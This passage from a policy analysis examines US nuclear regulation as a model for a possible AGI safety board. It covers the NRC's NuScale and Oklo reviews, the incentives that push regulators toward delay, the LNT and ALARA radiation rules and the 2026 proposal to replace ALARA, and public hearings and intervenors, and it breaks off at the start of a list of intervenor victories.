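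The 30 percent applies only to the containment building, which made up 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987. It may be too low, because Eash-Gates and colleagues counted some of the work that companies did to meet NRC quality rules as research and development. They also counted Westinghouse's new containment design as research and development, although safety was one of its aims. The design's steel shell was five times as thick as before, and the added thickness was the largest single reason for the cost increase after 1987.

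Builders also performed badly themselves. At Vogtle and V.C. Summer, crews placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's planning guides assumed. The Cato Institute, which is usually hostile to regulation, accepts that it is hard to separate the effects of rules from those of poor management and design choices. No study here supports an estimate of regulation's share of a plant's total cost. There is good evidence that regulation raised costs, especially when rules changed during construction, and equally good evidence that it was one of several causes.

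### NuScale's review

NuScale designed a small reactor that cools its core by natural circulation. In 2012, more than four years before it applied for certification, the company sent the NRC an analysis of where its design departed from existing rules. It applied on the last day of 2016, and staff accepted the application in March 2017. They finished their safety evaluation in August 2020, within the 42 months they had planned. Fortune (2023) reported that certification became final in January 2023, six years after NuScale applied. More than two of those years came after the safety evaluation, because the NRC certifies a design by issuing a regulation.

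NuScale said it spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of labour on the application, and that the first phase of the review alone took 115,000 hours. Most of the $500 million can't have been NRC fees, because even the most time-consuming certification on the NRC's list would cost about $82 million at the 2024 rate. The NRC's *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015) said that most of an $800 million estimate for another design was likewise for the designer's own development and testing. Fees understate the burden, however, since a company may run some tests only because the NRC requires them. The published figures don't separate those tests from work that a careful company would have done anyway.

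The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff’s Review* (2022) attributes the effort the review required to both NuScale and the NRC. NuScale applied before it had finished designing the required piping or testing an important valve in the emergency cooling system. Tests during the review led it to redesign the valve system, and staff then had to review the new version. Staff tracked 29 especially difficult issues, including a risk that the nuclear reaction could restart after the emergency cooling system had operated. NuScale also asked for 60 days to answer each question instead of the 30 the NRC had proposed, and met the 60-day deadline only about 70 percent of the time.

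The NRC admitted faults in its own review of NuScale's reactor design, and these admissions deserve more weight because an agency has reason to blame the applicant. Staff never gave NuScale an estimate of how many hours they would bill, and they noticed too late that they had exceeded their internal estimates. Reviewers worked on separate parts of the design and didn't always know how much their part mattered to its overall safety, so they sometimes spent too much effort on minor risks. NuScale complained that "regulatory burden has steadily increased from one applicant to the next", whether or not the added demands improved safety. It asked for a formal way to appeal staff interpretations, but the NRC refused, saying that applicants could already take disputes to senior managers or the commissioners.

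### Oklo's denial

Oklo, a start-up, applied in March 2020 to build a 1.5-megawatt reactor called Aurora in Idaho, after only limited talks with NRC staff. According to the NRC's *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022), staff found large gaps in the application but accepted it anyway under a process they invented for the purpose. They planned to spend five months getting the missing information and then set a schedule for the full review.

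NRC staff mainly asked about the worst credible accident and which parts of the plant were essential to safety. Oklo said the plant needed no safety-grade equipment to control the reaction, remove heat or contain radioactive material. That may be true of a very small reactor, but staff said Oklo never explained its reasoning in enough detail. In December 2020 Oklo asked them to pause. It sent two reports on its methods in July 2021 and revised them in October, but staff found both versions incomplete. The NRC denied the application in January 2022, almost 22 months after Oklo filed it.

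The NRC denied the application without finding that Aurora was unsafe, and Oklo was free to apply again. POWER's *NRC Dismisses Application for Oklo Advanced Nuclear Reactor* (2022) quotes the company as eager to continue working with the NRC. On the agency's account, this is a poor example of over-caution. The staff were arguably too accommodating in June 2020. If they had returned the application instead of accepting it for review, Oklo would have had a clear list of what was missing and no failed review on its record. An AGI safety board would face the same choice if a developer applied before finishing its safety tests.

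### Who gets blamed

A better argument that the NRC is too cautious is that regulators are more likely to be blamed for approving an unsafe reactor than for delaying a safe one. Investigators of a meltdown would look for whoever signed the approval, but people made ill by a coal plant that ran in place of a delayed reactor would never connect their illness with the NRC. A reviewer who is unsure therefore has reason to ask another question before approving a reactor. An AGI safety board would have the same incentive, because the public could trace a disaster to its approval but couldn't identify the patients whom a delayed system would have helped.

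The harm from reactors that were never built could be very large. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, a working paper by Poberejsky and Gex (2024), estimates that 2.3 million premature deaths could have been avoided if nuclear power had kept growing and displaced other energy sources. That figure is too high to use as a measure of the harm the NRC caused. The paper describes the country as on the way to a goal of 1,000 reactors by 2000, although utilities were cancelling orders well before Three Mile Island. It also attributes the stagnation to the accident's effect on public opinion rather than to licensing.

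If the argument from blame is right, a regulator will delay more often than it refuses, and the NRC's record fits that fairly well. It certified seven reactor designs from the mid-1990s to January 2023, the last of them NuScale's, but its staff concluded in *Lessons Learned* that most of their earlier reviews of new reactors had run late or taken a great deal of staff time.

The NRC usually replies that reviews take longer when applications are poor. The NuScale and Oklo applications both support this, but it doesn't excuse a reviewer who spends weeks on a minor risk. Caution can also serve the industry's interests, because one company's accident can raise costs for all the others. Rhodium Group notes that the NRC expanded its licensing requirements after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

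### Congress pushes for speed

Congress has tried to correct the imbalance by making delay more visible and giving it greater consequences. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 (NEIMA) led the NRC to publish standard schedules for its reviews, including 36 months for a combined licence like the one Oklo wanted. It also told the agency to find ways of approving advanced reactors in stages and to write the rules that became Part 53, which the NRC finished nearly two years before the deadline.

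The ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed with strong bipartisan support, introduced the lower hourly rate and required the change in the NRC's mission statement. Under section 501(a), the agency must license and regulate in a way that is efficient and "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The agency can still impose any limit that safety requires. Trump's order goes further and criticises the NRC for failing at "efficiently promoting" nuclear energy, a task close to the one Congress took away from nuclear regulators in 1974.

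Recent reviews have been much faster. Most of the figures below come from the NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* and measure the length of the safety review. The figures for Clinch River and Long Mott instead cover the time until the permit was issued.

| Project | Approval sought | Months planned | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos Hermes 1 | Construction permit | 21 | 18 |
| Kairos Hermes 2 | Construction permit | 14 | 10 |
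| NuScale US460 | Standard design approval | 24 | 22 |
| TerraPower Kemmerer 1 | Construction permit | 27 | 18 |
| TVA Clinch River | Construction permit | 17 | 14 |
| Long Mott | Construction permit | 18 | 18 |

The NRC (2026) announced the permit for Clinch River, a small reactor in Tennessee, in September 2026. The permit for Long Mott, a four-reactor plant in Texas, followed in November. In Newsroom America's *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026), Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, says "the new NRC" has proved that rigorous reviews can keep to predictable timelines.

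The improvement is real, but some of it predates the new NRC. Staff finished reviewing Hermes 1, a test reactor, in 2023, before either the ADVANCE Act or Trump's order. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, said in Nuclear Newswire's *Nuclear EOs* (2026) that the orders "accelerated and formalized what was already moving".

The figures also make the contrast with NuScale's first review look larger than it was. A construction permit requires less than a design certification, because the company must return for an operating licence. At Clinch River, the Tennessee Valley Authority had also held an early site permit since 2019. NuScale's second review was quicker partly because staff already knew the basic design. The official count of 22 months for that review also leaves out some of the wait. NuScale completed the application on 1 January 2023 and got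 approval on 29 May 2025, almost 29 months later.

Maria Korsnick, who heads the industry's trade association, says the NRC has become faster without lowering its safety standards. It is too early to know whether she is right, because the companies building at Kemmerer, Clinch River and Long Mott do not yet have operating licences, which will require the staff to judge final designs rather than preliminary ones.

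## The radiation rules: the linear no-threshold model and ALARA

Critics who call the NRC over-cautious often point to its radiation rules, which apply to hospitals, laboratories and industrial users as well as reactors. The rules depend on an assumption about doses so small that nobody has measured their effects directly.

Radiation harms people in two main ways. A large dose kills enough cells to cause burns, sickness or death. These effects appear only above a certain dose, so a regulator can set a limit safely below it. Smaller doses can damage DNA in ways that lead to cancer years later. A higher dose makes cancer more likely but not more severe, and scientists have not agreed on any dose below which radiation adds no cancer risk.

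The linear no-threshold model (LNT) assumes that the chance of cancer rises in proportion to the dose:

extra risk = *k* × dose

The sievert is a unit of dose weighted for biological harm. US rules mostly use the rem, which is a hundredth of a sievert. The NRC cites a *k* of 5 in 10,000 per rem, or 5 percent per sievert, for the risk of dying from cancer.

A threshold model instead puts the extra risk at zero up to some dose *T*, and at *k* × (dose − *T*) above it. Its supporters argue that cells repair DNA damage, so the body might fully undo the effects of a small enough dose. Under a third model, hormesis, small doses stimulate those repairs enough to lower the risk of cancer. All three models can fit the data at high doses, but they predict different risks at the low doses that radiation workers and people living near reactors get.

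LNT's users often make some allowance for repair by reducing *k* at low doses, because a dose received slowly seems to do less damage than the same dose received at once. The 5 percent figure already includes such a reduction, but the estimated risk still falls in a straight line, reaching zero only at zero dose.

### From one millisievert to a death toll

The NRC normally limits the dose a licensed facility can give a member of the public to 1 millisievert (100 millirem) a year. At 5 percent per sievert, that dose adds a one in 20,000 risk of dying of cancer. About 20 percent of Americans die of cancer anyway, so the dose raises one person's chance from 20 percent to 20.005 percent. If 20,000 people each got 1 millisievert, the formula would predict one cancer death in addition to the roughly 4,000 expected without the radiation.

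The same arithmetic gives stranger results when a tiny dose reaches a very large population. If 100 million people each get 0.01 millisieverts, each person's extra risk of death is one in 2 million, which hardly anyone would worry about. But the total dose is 1,000 person-sieverts (the number of people multiplied by the average dose), for which the formula predicts 50 deaths.

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent expert body whose recommendations many countries follow, advised against this kind of calculation in 2007. The calculation multiplies the least certain part of the model by a huge number of people. The result looks like a count of actual deaths, but the true number is zero if there is a threshold above 0.01 millisieverts.

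On the other hand, if LNT is right, those 50 people die even though nobody can identify them. Ignoring them would also let a polluter avoid responsibility by spreading its radiation thinly. The calculation is more useful for comparing two ways of doing a job than for forecasting deaths.

### Dose limits and the duty below them

The NRC limits workers to 5 rem (50 millisieverts) a year and members of the public to 100 millirem (1 millisievert) a year from a licensed facility. For comparison, the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, an independent expert body, estimates that the average American gets about 620 millirem a year from natural sources, medical scans and other man-made sources. *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), by the Environmental Protection Network, a group of former Environmental Protection Agency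 (EPA) staff, quotes this estimate.

Under LNT, even a dose within the limit carries some risk. The NRC calculates that 70 years at the public limit would add 0.35 percentage points to a person's 20 percent chance of dying from cancer. The same coefficient implies an extra risk of about 10 percentage points for a worker who received 5 rem every year for 40 years, or 200 rem in total. Hardly any workers receive doses that high, but the limit alone would allow them.

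The linear no-threshold model assumes that any dose carries some risk, so the NRC requires licensees to keep doses not only below the limits but "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). ALARA entered US rules in 1971. In 1990 the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) cut its recommended limit for workers to an average of 2 rem a year over five years. The NRC declined to adopt that limit in 1991, and in 2012 the commissioners rejected a staff proposal to start work on a lower one. The NRC's limits have therefore been less cautious than the ICRP's, and it has relied on ALARA for some of the protection that a lower limit provides elsewhere.

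"Reasonably" means a plant should weigh the dose it would avoid against the cost of avoiding it. In its guidance, the NRC values each person-rem avoided at $5,200 in 2014 dollars, or around $7,000 after inflation. The agency gets this figure by multiplying the value people place on small reductions in their risk of death by the cancer risk per rem. At 5 deaths per 10,000 person-rem, $5,200 per person-rem equals about $10 million for each death avoided.

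Suppose 20 workers are due to repair a pump, and each would get 0.25 rem, for a total of 5 person-rem. Temporary lead shielding would halve that total, saving 2.5 person-rem, but the crew installing it would get 0.5 person-rem. The net saving is 2 person-rem, worth $10,400. The plant should install the shielding if it costs $8,000, but can reasonably refuse if it costs $40,000.

In practice, many plants would pay the $40,000. The NRC has found that companies set their own values for a person-rem, which vary widely and are generally far above the agency's. A company that used $25,000 per person-rem would value the same shielding at $50,000. Supporters of ALARA can fairly say that this is the company's choice, but the company may also worry about what an inspector will consider reasonable.

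### What the studies can detect

LNT is very hard to test at low doses because cancer is so common. In a simple comparison between exposed and unexposed people, researchers would need to follow about 100,000 people in each group until death to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the extra deaths that LNT predicts from 100 millisieverts. They would need about 10 million per group for 10 millisieverts, and about a billion for 1 millisievert. Real studies get more information from their data by comparing people across a range of doses, but they face the same problem.

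The most influential evidence comes from the Life Span Study of atomic bomb survivors from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In a 2012 analysis, Ozasa and colleagues followed 86,611 survivors with individual dose estimates from 1950 to 2003. For someone exposed at age 30, the death rate from solid cancers (those other than blood cancers) was about 42 percent higher at age 70 for each gray of dose. For the radiation that matters most here, 1 gray is about 1 sievert. When the researchers tested for a threshold dose, their best estimate was zero.

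The study covers men, women and children, and a wide range of doses. But the lowest dose range in which Ozasa and colleagues found a statistically significant increase was 0 to 200 milligray. The ICRP, in a passage the NRC quotes, says the pattern becomes hard to see below about 100 milligray. The survivors also got their doses almost instantly, while a reactor worker's dose builds up over a career, which gives cells time to repair damage.

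The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) examines radiation doses received slowly. Its 2023 results, published in the *BMJ* by Richardson and colleagues, cover 309,932 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, of whom 28,089 had died of solid cancers. The death rate from these cancers rose by 52 percent per gray, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 27 to 77 percent. For total doses below 100 milligray, the estimated increase per gray was about twice as large but less certain.

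This is the best direct evidence against the idea that slow, low doses are harmless. It also counts against the idea that LNT greatly exaggerates their risk, because the increase per gray was no smaller than among the bomb survivors. Smoking may have affected the results, since the researchers didn't know who smoked, but leaving out lung cancer as a partial check changed them only modestly. The results can't show what happens at 1 or 2 milligray, and they provide little information about children, who don't work in nuclear plants.

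The Million Person Study combines records of about a million American workers and veterans, including nuclear plant staff, industrial radiographers, medical workers and soldiers who took part in atomic tests. Its results so far are more mixed. In results published in 2022 for about 135,000 nuclear power plant workers, the death rate from most types of leukaemia rose by about 15 percent per 100 milligray, though the confidence interval only just excluded zero. The researchers found little or no increase in solid cancers. Combining more groups should narrow the uncertainty, although the groups differ in how well employers measured their doses.

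Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) describes the published results of both worker studies as supporting a linear link between dose and some cancers, even at low doses. This is fair if "low" means tens of milligray. Below that, LNT and its competing models are all extrapolations.

The Environmental Protection Network argues that the dispute about doses near zero hardly matters, because everyone already gets several millisieverts a year and a facility's radiation adds to that. This is a good argument against a threshold in lifetime dose, since a person's background dose would exceed a small threshold within a few years. It is weaker against a threshold in dose rate. If cells can repair damage as fast as it occurs at twice the natural dose rate, a small addition would still do no harm.

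### The petitions of 2015

In 2015 the NRC received three petitions asking it to stop basing its rules on LNT. The petitioners argued for hormesis. They wanted the agency to drop ALARA and raise the worker limit to 10 rem a year and the public limit to the same level, 100 times the existing public limit. They also asked it to end the lower limits for pregnant women and children.

The NRC took six years to answer and rejected all three petitions in August 2021. It found no compelling evidence that hormesis was a valid basis for safety rules, and noted that none of the main national or international advisory bodies supported using it. Some commenters on the petitions had said that ALARA imposed excessive costs and held back the industry. The agency replied that ALARA required reasonable measures to track and reduce doses, but did not require a plant to reach the lowest possible dose or use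 every available method.

The petitioners asked for far more than the evidence could justify, so the NRC could easily reject their petitions. It would have had more trouble answering an argument for keeping LNT but applying it less strictly, which the agency itself made five years later.

### The 2026 proposal

In May 2025, President Trump's order to overhaul the NRC told the agency to reconsider both LNT and ALARA. According to *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026), the order said that they "lack sound scientific basis" and that they forced plants to guard against radiation below natural levels. It told the NRC to consider "determinate" limits instead, meaning fixed doses below which no further action would be required. The Department of Energy dropped ALARA from its own rules first, without asking for public comment.

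In March 2026, E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026) reported, citing anonymous sources, that the NRC's draft would also discontinue LNT. But the proposal the agency published on 15 July kept it. The NRC called the linear model the most appropriate available and said science did not support a safe threshold for cancer. It cited a 2020 analysis which concluded that even if a threshold existed, it would be no higher than 1 rem, well below the annual limit for workers.

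The wording is less clear than that conclusion, because the NRC also says it will use "selected aspects" of the linear model rather than adhere strictly to LNT and its emphasis on having no threshold. An agency can't coherently accept that risk falls in a straight line to zero dose while setting aside the claim that there is no threshold. In practice, the NRC still uses LNT to calculate risks but no longer wants the model to create an open-ended duty to reduce them.

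The proposal leaves the basic dose limits unchanged but makes it easier to exceed them, as a summary by lawyers at Holland & Knight sets out (Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026), in *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework*):

| Subject | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Worker dose | 5 rem a year, with an exception for special cases | 5 rem a year, or up to 10 rem in one year if the five-year total stays within 25 rem |
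| Public dose | 100 millirem a year, or up to 500 with NRC approval | 100 millirem a year, or more with NRC approval and no fixed cap |
| Public dose in any hour | 2 millirem | No limit |
| Radioactive air emissions | 10 millirem a year | 25 millirem a year, or more if a company shows that cutting them costs too much |
| Doses below the limits | ALARA | Graded approach |

The existing exception for workers involves so much paperwork that no company has used it since the NRC created it in 1991. The proposed one would be easier to use.

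Under the graded approach, a company takes specified steps as expected doses rise. A worker who might get more than 100 millirem a year must have radiation training, and one who might get more than 500 must have individual monitoring. The NRC already requires both. For other measures, the agency plans guidance that would let a company reject those that cost more than a reasonable amount, such as $5,200, per person-rem averted. Companies could ignore projected public doses below 25 millirem a year without analysing them.

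The decision on the pump repair would therefore be much the same as when a company applies ALARA sensibly. The $8,000 shielding would pass the test, and the $40,000 shielding would fail. The $5,200 figure also comes from a cancer risk per rem, so the replacement for ALARA still relies on the linear model. But a company would have firmer grounds to stop reducing doses, and less reason to look for cheap reductions that no rule specifically required.

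### A saving of $9.53 million a year

The NRC estimates that the whole package would save the industry about $9.53 million a year, the agency itself about $704,000, and the states that license radioactive materials under agreements with it $244,000. These savings are small for a change of this importance. By comparison, NRC fees alone have averaged about $57 million for a single reactor design certification. The Environmental Protection Network calculates that the industry's saving is about $560 for each of more than 17,000 licences.

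The estimate is hard to reconcile with the NRC's statements that ALARA has at times caused "significant economic costs" and may do society more harm than the radiation it prevents. If ALARA were a major burden on today's plants, removing it should save them more than this. But the figure could be modest for reasons consistent with those statements. The NRC says that existing companies need not change anything, and many may keep programmes they have already paid for. It also says it could not quantify some of the savings. The largest savings might come from reactors that nobody has built yet, whose designers could use less shielding or simpler equipment.

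The NRC has not offered enough evidence for that last possibility. The Environmental Protection Network asked the agency to name projects that ALARA or the emission limits had delayed or forced developers to redesign. It also asked why new reactors need looser rules if they are as safe as their developers say. A company with a safer design should find the existing rules easier to meet. Until the NRC or the industry names such projects, the best available figure is the NRC's own estimate, which suggests that ALARA adds little to the cost of nuclear power.

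The saving would also be canceled out if the total dose to workers and the public rose by about 1,830 person-rem a year, valued at $5,200 per person-rem. That is less than 20 person-rem for each of the 94 power reactors, and by the NRC's coefficient the whole increase would cause about one death a year. The agency's draft analysis did not estimate how much doses would rise. According to the Environmental Protection Network, the analysis listed increased exposure under "benefits" and described the health effects as of "unknown magnitude" but probably minimal.

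This is a more serious fault than removing ALARA. A regulator can accept LNT and still decide that some risks are too small to be worth reducing. But if it accepts LNT, it can use the model to estimate the extra deaths, and it should publish that estimate next to the savings.

### Supporters and critics

Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told reporters the agency was not lowering its safety standards. "We're just removing the ambiguity," he said (McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). He expected few changes at existing large reactors but thought clearer requirements would help companies designing small ones. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, had already complained that people often treat ALARA as a duty to minimise doses rather than to balance costs and benefits.

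Some independent specialists partly agree. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, told Nuclear News that people had "consistently misinterpreted" ALARA and that the proposal was broadly consistent with current science. But he said that the NRC had failed to acknowledge important studies supporting LNT. He also called the savings "quite small" and warned that workers might demand higher pay if their doses rose. He added that current emissions limits are so low that it is easy to rebut claims that nuclear plants harm their neighbours, and that raising the limits would weaken that defence.

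Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University and a member of the ICRP, supported the change to a graded approach but objected to several details. She thought employers should monitor individual workers from 100 millirem a year, not 500. She also thought it inconsistent to let workers exceed the annual limit without considering their lifetime dose. And she worried that employers might reward workers for accepting higher doses, which would make their consent not fully voluntary.

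In *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026), the attorneys general of Illinois, California and nine other states asked the NRC to withdraw the proposal. They argued that the agency had upheld ALARA in 2021 and now wanted to remove it without citing any newer research. They also said that the NRC had given no data on ALARA violations or their costs, and had shown only that the rule was "susceptible to" inconsistent enforcement. INWORKS, the most important new result, supports the NRC's 2021 position.

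The attorneys general also found an inconsistency in the proposal. The NRC objects that ALARA is subjective, but it would replace the limit of 2 millirem in any hour, which an inspector can check with a meter, with judgments based on annual doses and individual cases. The attorneys general are less convincing when they describe ALARA as straightforward. Companies disagree widely about how much a person-rem is worth, so ALARA is unclear, although better guidance might fix that.

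The Organization of Agreement States, which represents the state regulators, proposed that. It pointed out that more than 16,000 licence holders would have to adjust their programmes to solve what seemed to be a problem of interpretation. The NRC had considered clarifying ALARA but decided that this would not bring lasting change. That is plausible, because decades of guidance had given only circular definitions of "reasonable". But the NRC could have kept ALARA in the rules and tried a binding limit on cost, such as the $5,200 figure.

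Even the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which promotes advanced reactors, was cautious, saying that any change should follow the best available science and keep the public's trust. The NRC made that harder by giving people 45 days to comment and refusing requests for more time. At a public meeting in August, its research director, Mike Franovich, said an extension would interfere with carrying out the president's order (*NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA*, Nuclear News, 2026). The agency had allowed 120 days for comments on Part 53, its new licensing route, and received 173, compared with more than 1,750 on the radiation proposal.

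By the summer, the NRC no longer expected to meet the order's deadline of 23 November 2026. In July, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance listed 31 December as the expected date for a final rule. Its *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), updated on 1 September, moved that date to 17 February 2027. ALARA remains in force until a final rule takes effect.

### When a precaution becomes the standing rule

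In 1991 the NRC said that nobody had firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer, and that it was adopting LNT as a matter of policy because it lacked convincing evidence of a threshold. This put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to relax the rules. Critics had little chance of meeting that burden, since a study of the effects of 1 millisievert might need a billion people in each group.

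An assumption that nobody can disprove may last a long time even if it is false, and people build their practices on it. Companies hired radiation staff, set their own dollar values for a person-rem and trained workers to treat every avoidable dose as a failure. The NRC now says that the test of reasonableness gradually gave way to an expectation that plants should use any available method of reducing doses. If so, the agency is partly to blame, because it published a dollar value for a person-rem and then allowed an expectation that plants would spend far more.

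The same burden of proof also protected LNT from political pressure. A president told the NRC that LNT lacked a sound scientific basis, but the agency, under a chair he had chosen, kept it because it had no better model. Kriha and colleagues note that keeping LNT makes the proposal easier to defend in court, since the NRC had reached the same conclusion in 2021. ALARA was more vulnerable to that pressure because it depends on a judgment about what is reasonable, which new leaders can change without new evidence.

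An AGI safety board would need assumptions of this kind. It might treat a system as capable of helping someone build a biological weapon until tests showed otherwise, and developers could find that assumption as hard to disprove as LNT. The board would have less evidence for it, since LNT at least extrapolates from cancers that doctors counted in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. When the board adopts such an assumption, it would be wise to write down what evidence would change its mind and how much it will ask developers to spend in the meantime.

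## Public challenges to licences: hearings and intervenors

A person who thinks the NRC is about to license an unsafe plant can challenge the application before the agency's own judges. Section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives this right to "any person whose interest may be affected" by the licence. The judges hear the challenge in a contested hearing, which resembles a trial. A person, group or government that they admit to the hearing is called an intervenor. Supporters value these hearings as an outside check on an agency whose staff deal mostly with industry. Critics think opponents of nuclear reactors use them to delay projects without being able to show that the reactors are unsafe.

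### From notice to court

Suppose a utility applies to build a reactor beside a river, and people living nearby think its flood analysis uses outdated rainfall records. Once NRC staff accept the application for review, the agency publishes a notice, and the residents have 60 days to request a hearing.

People who want to challenge a licence must show standing, which means that the licence could harm them and that a ruling in their favour could prevent the harm. For a new power reactor, the NRC's judges normally presume standing for anyone who lives within about 50 miles.

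They must also submit at least one contention, which is a specific, supported objection. The residents would have to identify the part of the application they dispute and give facts or an expert's opinion to show that it breaks a legal requirement. Just saying that the plant could flood wouldn't be enough. They could argue that the application leaves out something the rules require, or that what it includes is wrong. But they couldn't use the hearing to challenge an NRC rule. Someone who thinks the public radiation limit is too high, for example, has to petition the agency to change it.

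The applicant and the NRC's staff then file answers, and the residents reply. A licensing board, normally one lawyer and two scientists or engineers, decides whether the residents have standing and an admissible contention. If they do, the two sides disclose documents and submit written testimony, and the board questions the witnesses. The board's decision takes effect immediately by default, even if the loser appeals to the commissioners. After the commissioners rule, a losing party can ask a federal appeals court to overturn the decision.

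### Hearings when nobody objects

Section 189a also requires the NRC to hold a hearing on every application for a construction permit, early site permit or combined licence, even if nobody objects. When the NRC gave notice of an application for two small reactors at Palisades in Michigan, it therefore said it would hold this mandatory hearing, and it gave opponents 60 days to request a separate, contested one.

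A mandatory hearing is uncontested. The applicant and the NRC's staff have usually settled their differences by then, and the presiding officer checks whether the staff reviewed the application properly. The NRC (2026) recounted in a June policy statement how the commissioners had handed the job of presiding to others, taken it back and reduced the hearing to written submissions. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) notes that the construction permits for Hermes 2 and Kemmerer went through a hearing format that the commissioners approved in 2024.

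The policy statement replaces that version with an informal meeting. According to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC could hold mandatory hearings sooner* (2026), the agency wants to hold it near the start of the review instead of after the staff have finished. People who attend can raise concerns while the design is still easy to change. But the meeting can't test the staff's conclusions, because the staff won't have reached any yet.

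### What the courts required and refused to require

The Calvert Cliffs ruling of 1971 forced the AEC to look for a plant's environmental effects even when nobody had raised them. Under the AEC's rules, licensing boards had ignored these effects unless a party to the case objected to them. The court held that this broke the new environmental law. The agency could not "sit back, like an umpire" and rule only on the objections it received, since a plant with no organised opponents can still damage a river. The ruling also made the AEC consider environmental effects at plants already under construction.

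In April 2026 the NRC (2026) removed the rules requiring presiding officers to make specific environmental findings in mandatory hearings. According to Morgan Lewis' *Up & Atom*, the agency's reason was that these hearings do not call for specific, detailed findings. The change removes one of the points at which someone other than the staff had to examine the staff's environmental review. The staff must still carry out that review, so the agency has not returned to the practice the court condemned.

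In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed a lower court that had thrown out the AEC's decision to license a reactor in Vermont. The lower court had ruled that way because opponents had not been able to cross-examine experts on nuclear waste when the agency wrote a rule on the subject. The Supreme Court held that courts could make the agency follow the procedures Congress had written into law, but could not add others they thought fairer. It also said that intervenors had to state their objections clearly enough for the agency to examine them, and should not use hearings merely to obstruct.

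After *Vermont Yankee*, the NRC was largely free to decide how people could use their right to a hearing, as long as it didn't abolish the right. In 1984, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the NRC had denied that right by barring intervenors from litigating the results of emergency drills, even though the agency relied on those drills when it licensed plants. The court held that the NRC could not exclude an issue from the hearing if its licensing decision depended on that issue.

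### Harder to get in, and less to do inside

Before 1989, an intervenor could get a contention admitted by stating it with reasonable specificity and giving some basis for it. Some intervenors then looked for evidence through the agency's discovery process, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions. In 1989 the NRC began requiring intervenors to provide facts or expert opinion at the outset and to show a genuine dispute with the application.

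The NRC had good reason to object to speculative contentions, because a hearing on one occupies several experts for months. But the change made it much harder to challenge anything an outsider could discover only by asking the company questions. It also meant people had to hire experts before they knew whether they would get a hearing.

The Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the 1989 rule in court, arguing that some problems become apparent only when the NRC's staff publish their own analysis, long after the deadline for contentions. In 1990 the appeals court in Washington upheld the rule as written. The court did not rule out a later challenge if the NRC ever used the rule to exclude a material issue that nobody could have raised in time.

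The NRC's *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004) then changed the process after admission by making informal hearings the default for most licensing cases. Parties lost the automatic right to cross-examine each other's witnesses and instead had to suggest questions for the judges to ask. Standard disclosures replaced most discovery. The NRC expected a wave of applications for new plants, licence renewals and waste storage sites, and wanted hearings to take less of everyone's time.

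Citizens' groups sued over the rules limiting cross-examination, arguing that federal law guaranteed it. The federal appeals court in Boston upheld the rules in December 2004 because a board could still allow cross-examination when it was needed to establish the facts. The judges thought the rules came close to the limit of what the law permitted, so it is doubtful that a court would uphold further restrictions.

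Courts have also let the NRC enforce its deadlines strictly. When a whistleblowers' group asked for more time to oppose the renewal of Calvert Cliffs' licence, the agency required it to show "unavoidable and extreme circumstances", and in 2000 the Washington court accepted that test. The NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) acknowledges that the agency has not regularly applied the test in recent years and has often granted extensions for ordinary reasons, such as the complexity of an application.

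### Shoreham and Seabrook

Critics of intervention often cite Shoreham, a reactor that the Long Island Lighting Company finished in the 1980s at a cost of about $5.5 billion and never ran commercially. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required an emergency plan for the area within about 10 miles of each plant. In 1983 Suffolk County concluded that people could not evacuate Long Island safely and refused to take part in planning. New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, supported the county. The company wrote a plan staffed by its own employees, and the county and state fought the plan in NRC hearings for years.

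The county and state failed to block Shoreham's licence at the NRC. The NRC changed its rules to let it approve an emergency plan without local governments' cooperation, and it dismissed the county and state from the case for failing to hand over evidence. It licensed the plant to run at full power in April 1989. By then the company had agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar so that the state could close it.

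The hearings gave the plant's opponents time to reach that agreement, and meanwhile the company paid interest on a finished reactor. But the county and the governor refused to cooperate, and would have been a serious obstacle even without a right to a hearing. The company had also caused some of the delay itself. During tests in 1983, a crankshaft broke in one of its emergency generators, which the county had raised doubts about.

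Seabrook, in New Hampshire, faced nearly the same campaign but opened. Its owners finished the first reactor in 1986, but Massachusetts, whose border is a few miles away, refused to help plan an evacuation. The lead owner went bankrupt in 1988, partly because it could not charge customers for a plant that wasn't running. The NRC granted a full-power licence in March 1990. In both cases opponents used the hearings mainly to cause costly delays, and each plant's survival depended on its owners and the state government.

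### How often do challengers win?

Data on public challenges to licences are limited. The most useful figures are forecasts the NRC made to estimate the savings from its new hearing rule, reported in an investment newsletter, *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026). The agency expects hearing requests in about 15 proceedings a year. It expects to grant the requests in about 60 percent of these proceedings, and expects about a third to reach an evidentiary hearing. The forecasts don't show how many individual contentions boards reject or how often intervenors win.

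Well-documented victories are rare, and many did not last:

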